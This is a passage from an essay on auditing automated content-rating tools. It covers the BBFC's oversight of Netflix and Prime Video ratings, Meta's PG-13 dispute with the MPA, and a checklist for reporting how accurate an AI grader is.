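Users also need a way to get wrong decisions overturned. A platform needs someone who can overrule its grader, as Australia's Board can overrule classification tools, and a deadline for doing so. Appeals mostly concern posts that the grader removed, so reporting posts that it left up should be equally easy. If a reviewer overturns a decision because the grader misread a rule, the company should look for earlier decisions with the same mistake instead of waiting for each user to complain.

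### How the BBFC supervises Netflix and Prime Video

Two streaming services give their own titles British age ratings under a similar arrangement. The BBFC (2019) announced a year-long pilot in which Netflix would use an algorithm to apply the BBFC's guidelines, while the BBFC set the standards and audited the ratings. Netflix now rates its catalogue in-house, and the BBFC audits part of it each month. The current agreement runs until at least late 2028.

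Prime Video followed on 1 July 2025 after a 12-month pilot, beginning with Amazon's originals and exclusives (BBFC, 2025). Licensed titles keep their existing BBFC ratings. The BBFC audits Prime Video's ratings, regularly trains its staff, and plans a similar arrangement for future HBO Max releases.

Much of this is worth copying. Each service went through a pilot before rating on its own, Prime Video began with part of its catalogue, and audits continue after approval. Netflix's agreement has an end date, so both sides must decide again whether to continue. A company could likewise let a grader's approval expire after a year unless the grader passes a new test.

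In its announcements, the BBFC doesn't say how many titles it audits, how it picks them or how many ratings it changes. Australia publishes such counts, but they can't give an error rate because its checks are targeted. If the BBFC checked 30 random Netflix titles a month and 95% of the ratings were right, the margin of error would be nearly eight percentage points for one month's result and about two for a year's. The BBFC does report that 96% of parents find its ratings on Netflix helpful, but that figure, like the Dutch surveys, measures trust more than accuracy.

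Audits matter even more for CLEARD, an AI tool that the BBFC (2025) began piloting to produce ratings for several countries from one expert viewing. If the expert misses a scene, every country's rating may be wrong, and comparing the ratings won't reveal the mistake. To catch such mistakes, a second expert would have to watch a random sample of titles without seeing the first expert's notes.

### What "PG-13" could mean on Instagram

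On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that Instagram's accounts for teenagers would be "guided by" PG-13, the American film rating that warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which owns the rating and runs the board that assigns it, objected the same day and sent a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. According to Fortune (2025), the MPA also called Meta's claim that its settings were "generally aligned with movie ratings for ages 13+" false and highly misleading.

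The MPA's main argument was about process. In a letter quoted in TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’*, it said that independent parents watch a whole film, weigh its elements in context and reach a consensus. It argued that Meta's settings "literally cannot" be guided by or aligned with PG-13 because Meta didn't follow that process.

That goes too far as a general rule. Australia approves classification tools because their decisions are consistent with the Board's, although the tools work quite differently. But anyone who claims alignment needs to compare decisions, because two similar policies can still produce very different decisions. Meta instead said that it had reviewed its *policies* against film-rating criteria and parents' feedback.

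Comparing decisions would be difficult here because the MPA's board doesn't rate social media posts, so no post has an official PG-13 label. Meta could ask parents to apply the public film criteria to a random sample of posts, measure how well the parents agree with one another, and then compare their labels with what teenage accounts show. A good result would support a statement such as "our settings matched a panel of parents on 90% of 1,000 posts". It wouldn't entitle Meta to say the posts were rated PG-13, because only the board can give that rating.

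The dispute ended in a settlement on 31 March 2026. The MPA (2026) announced that Meta would substantially reduce its references to PG-13 from 15 April and add a disclaimer saying that the MPA is not rating Instagram content or endorsing the settings, and that the experience may differ because a moderation system is not a ratings board. Meta had already replaced "guided by" with "inspired by" in December. Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) uses the new wording for the international launch, but still describes the goal as showing teenagers content similar to that in an age-appropriate film.

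Meta can say "inspired by" without testing any posts, because the phrase describes where the criteria came from. The announced settlement changed the wording but not the moderation policies, and it didn't require a comparison of decisions. The new wording therefore makes it clearer to parents who is responsible for the settings, without giving them any new information about how often the settings work.

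Rating boards' own claims need the same care. In an early test, a tagging tool that the BBFC was developing with Amazon Web Services reached "80% accuracy when identifying content issues". A tool that flags nothing can score as high if the issues are rare enough. Advanced Television's *BBFC deploys AI tool to classify HBO Max library* (2026) reports that the BBFC tested the tool it used for HBO Max against its key content issues, but gives no result. A reader would learn much more from the number of scenes tested, missed and wrongly flagged than from either statement.

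### A reporting checklist

Fiedler's checklist covers corrected scores. The checklist below adds items on the panel, the acceptance rule and monitoring. The example describes an invented grader with the error rates used for Models X and Y.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Use and policy | Estimates how often a chatbot breaks harassment policy 3.2 |
| Grader | Dated model version, full prompt, settings, threshold and treatment of unreadable answers |
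| Test items | 400 permitted responses chosen at random, 100 violations from past human reviews, none used to write the prompt |
| Panel | Five trained lay raters per item, working alone with the full policy |
| Acceptance rule | Written before the test: margin of 5 points, sensitivity above 70%, false alarms below 6% |
| Agreement | Panelists with each other 91%, grader with panelists 90%, difference −1 point (−4 to +2) |
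| Missed violations | 20 of 100, sensitivity 80% (71% to 87%) |
| False alarms | 12 of 400, specificity 97% (95% to 98%) |
| Clauses | Counts for each clause, including those with too few items to judge |
| Contested items | Results by panel vote, and how often the grader answers "unclear" |
| Violation rate | Flagged 8.0%, corrected 6.5% (4.2% to 8.7%), with the method named |
| Comparisons between models | Sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals |
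| Monitoring | 200 fresh labels a week, changes that trigger a retest, date when approval expires |
| Overturned decisions | Who can overturn a label, how to ask, and how many they overturned |
| Claim | "Met our limits on these 500 responses under policy 3.2", with no mention of a board that took no part |
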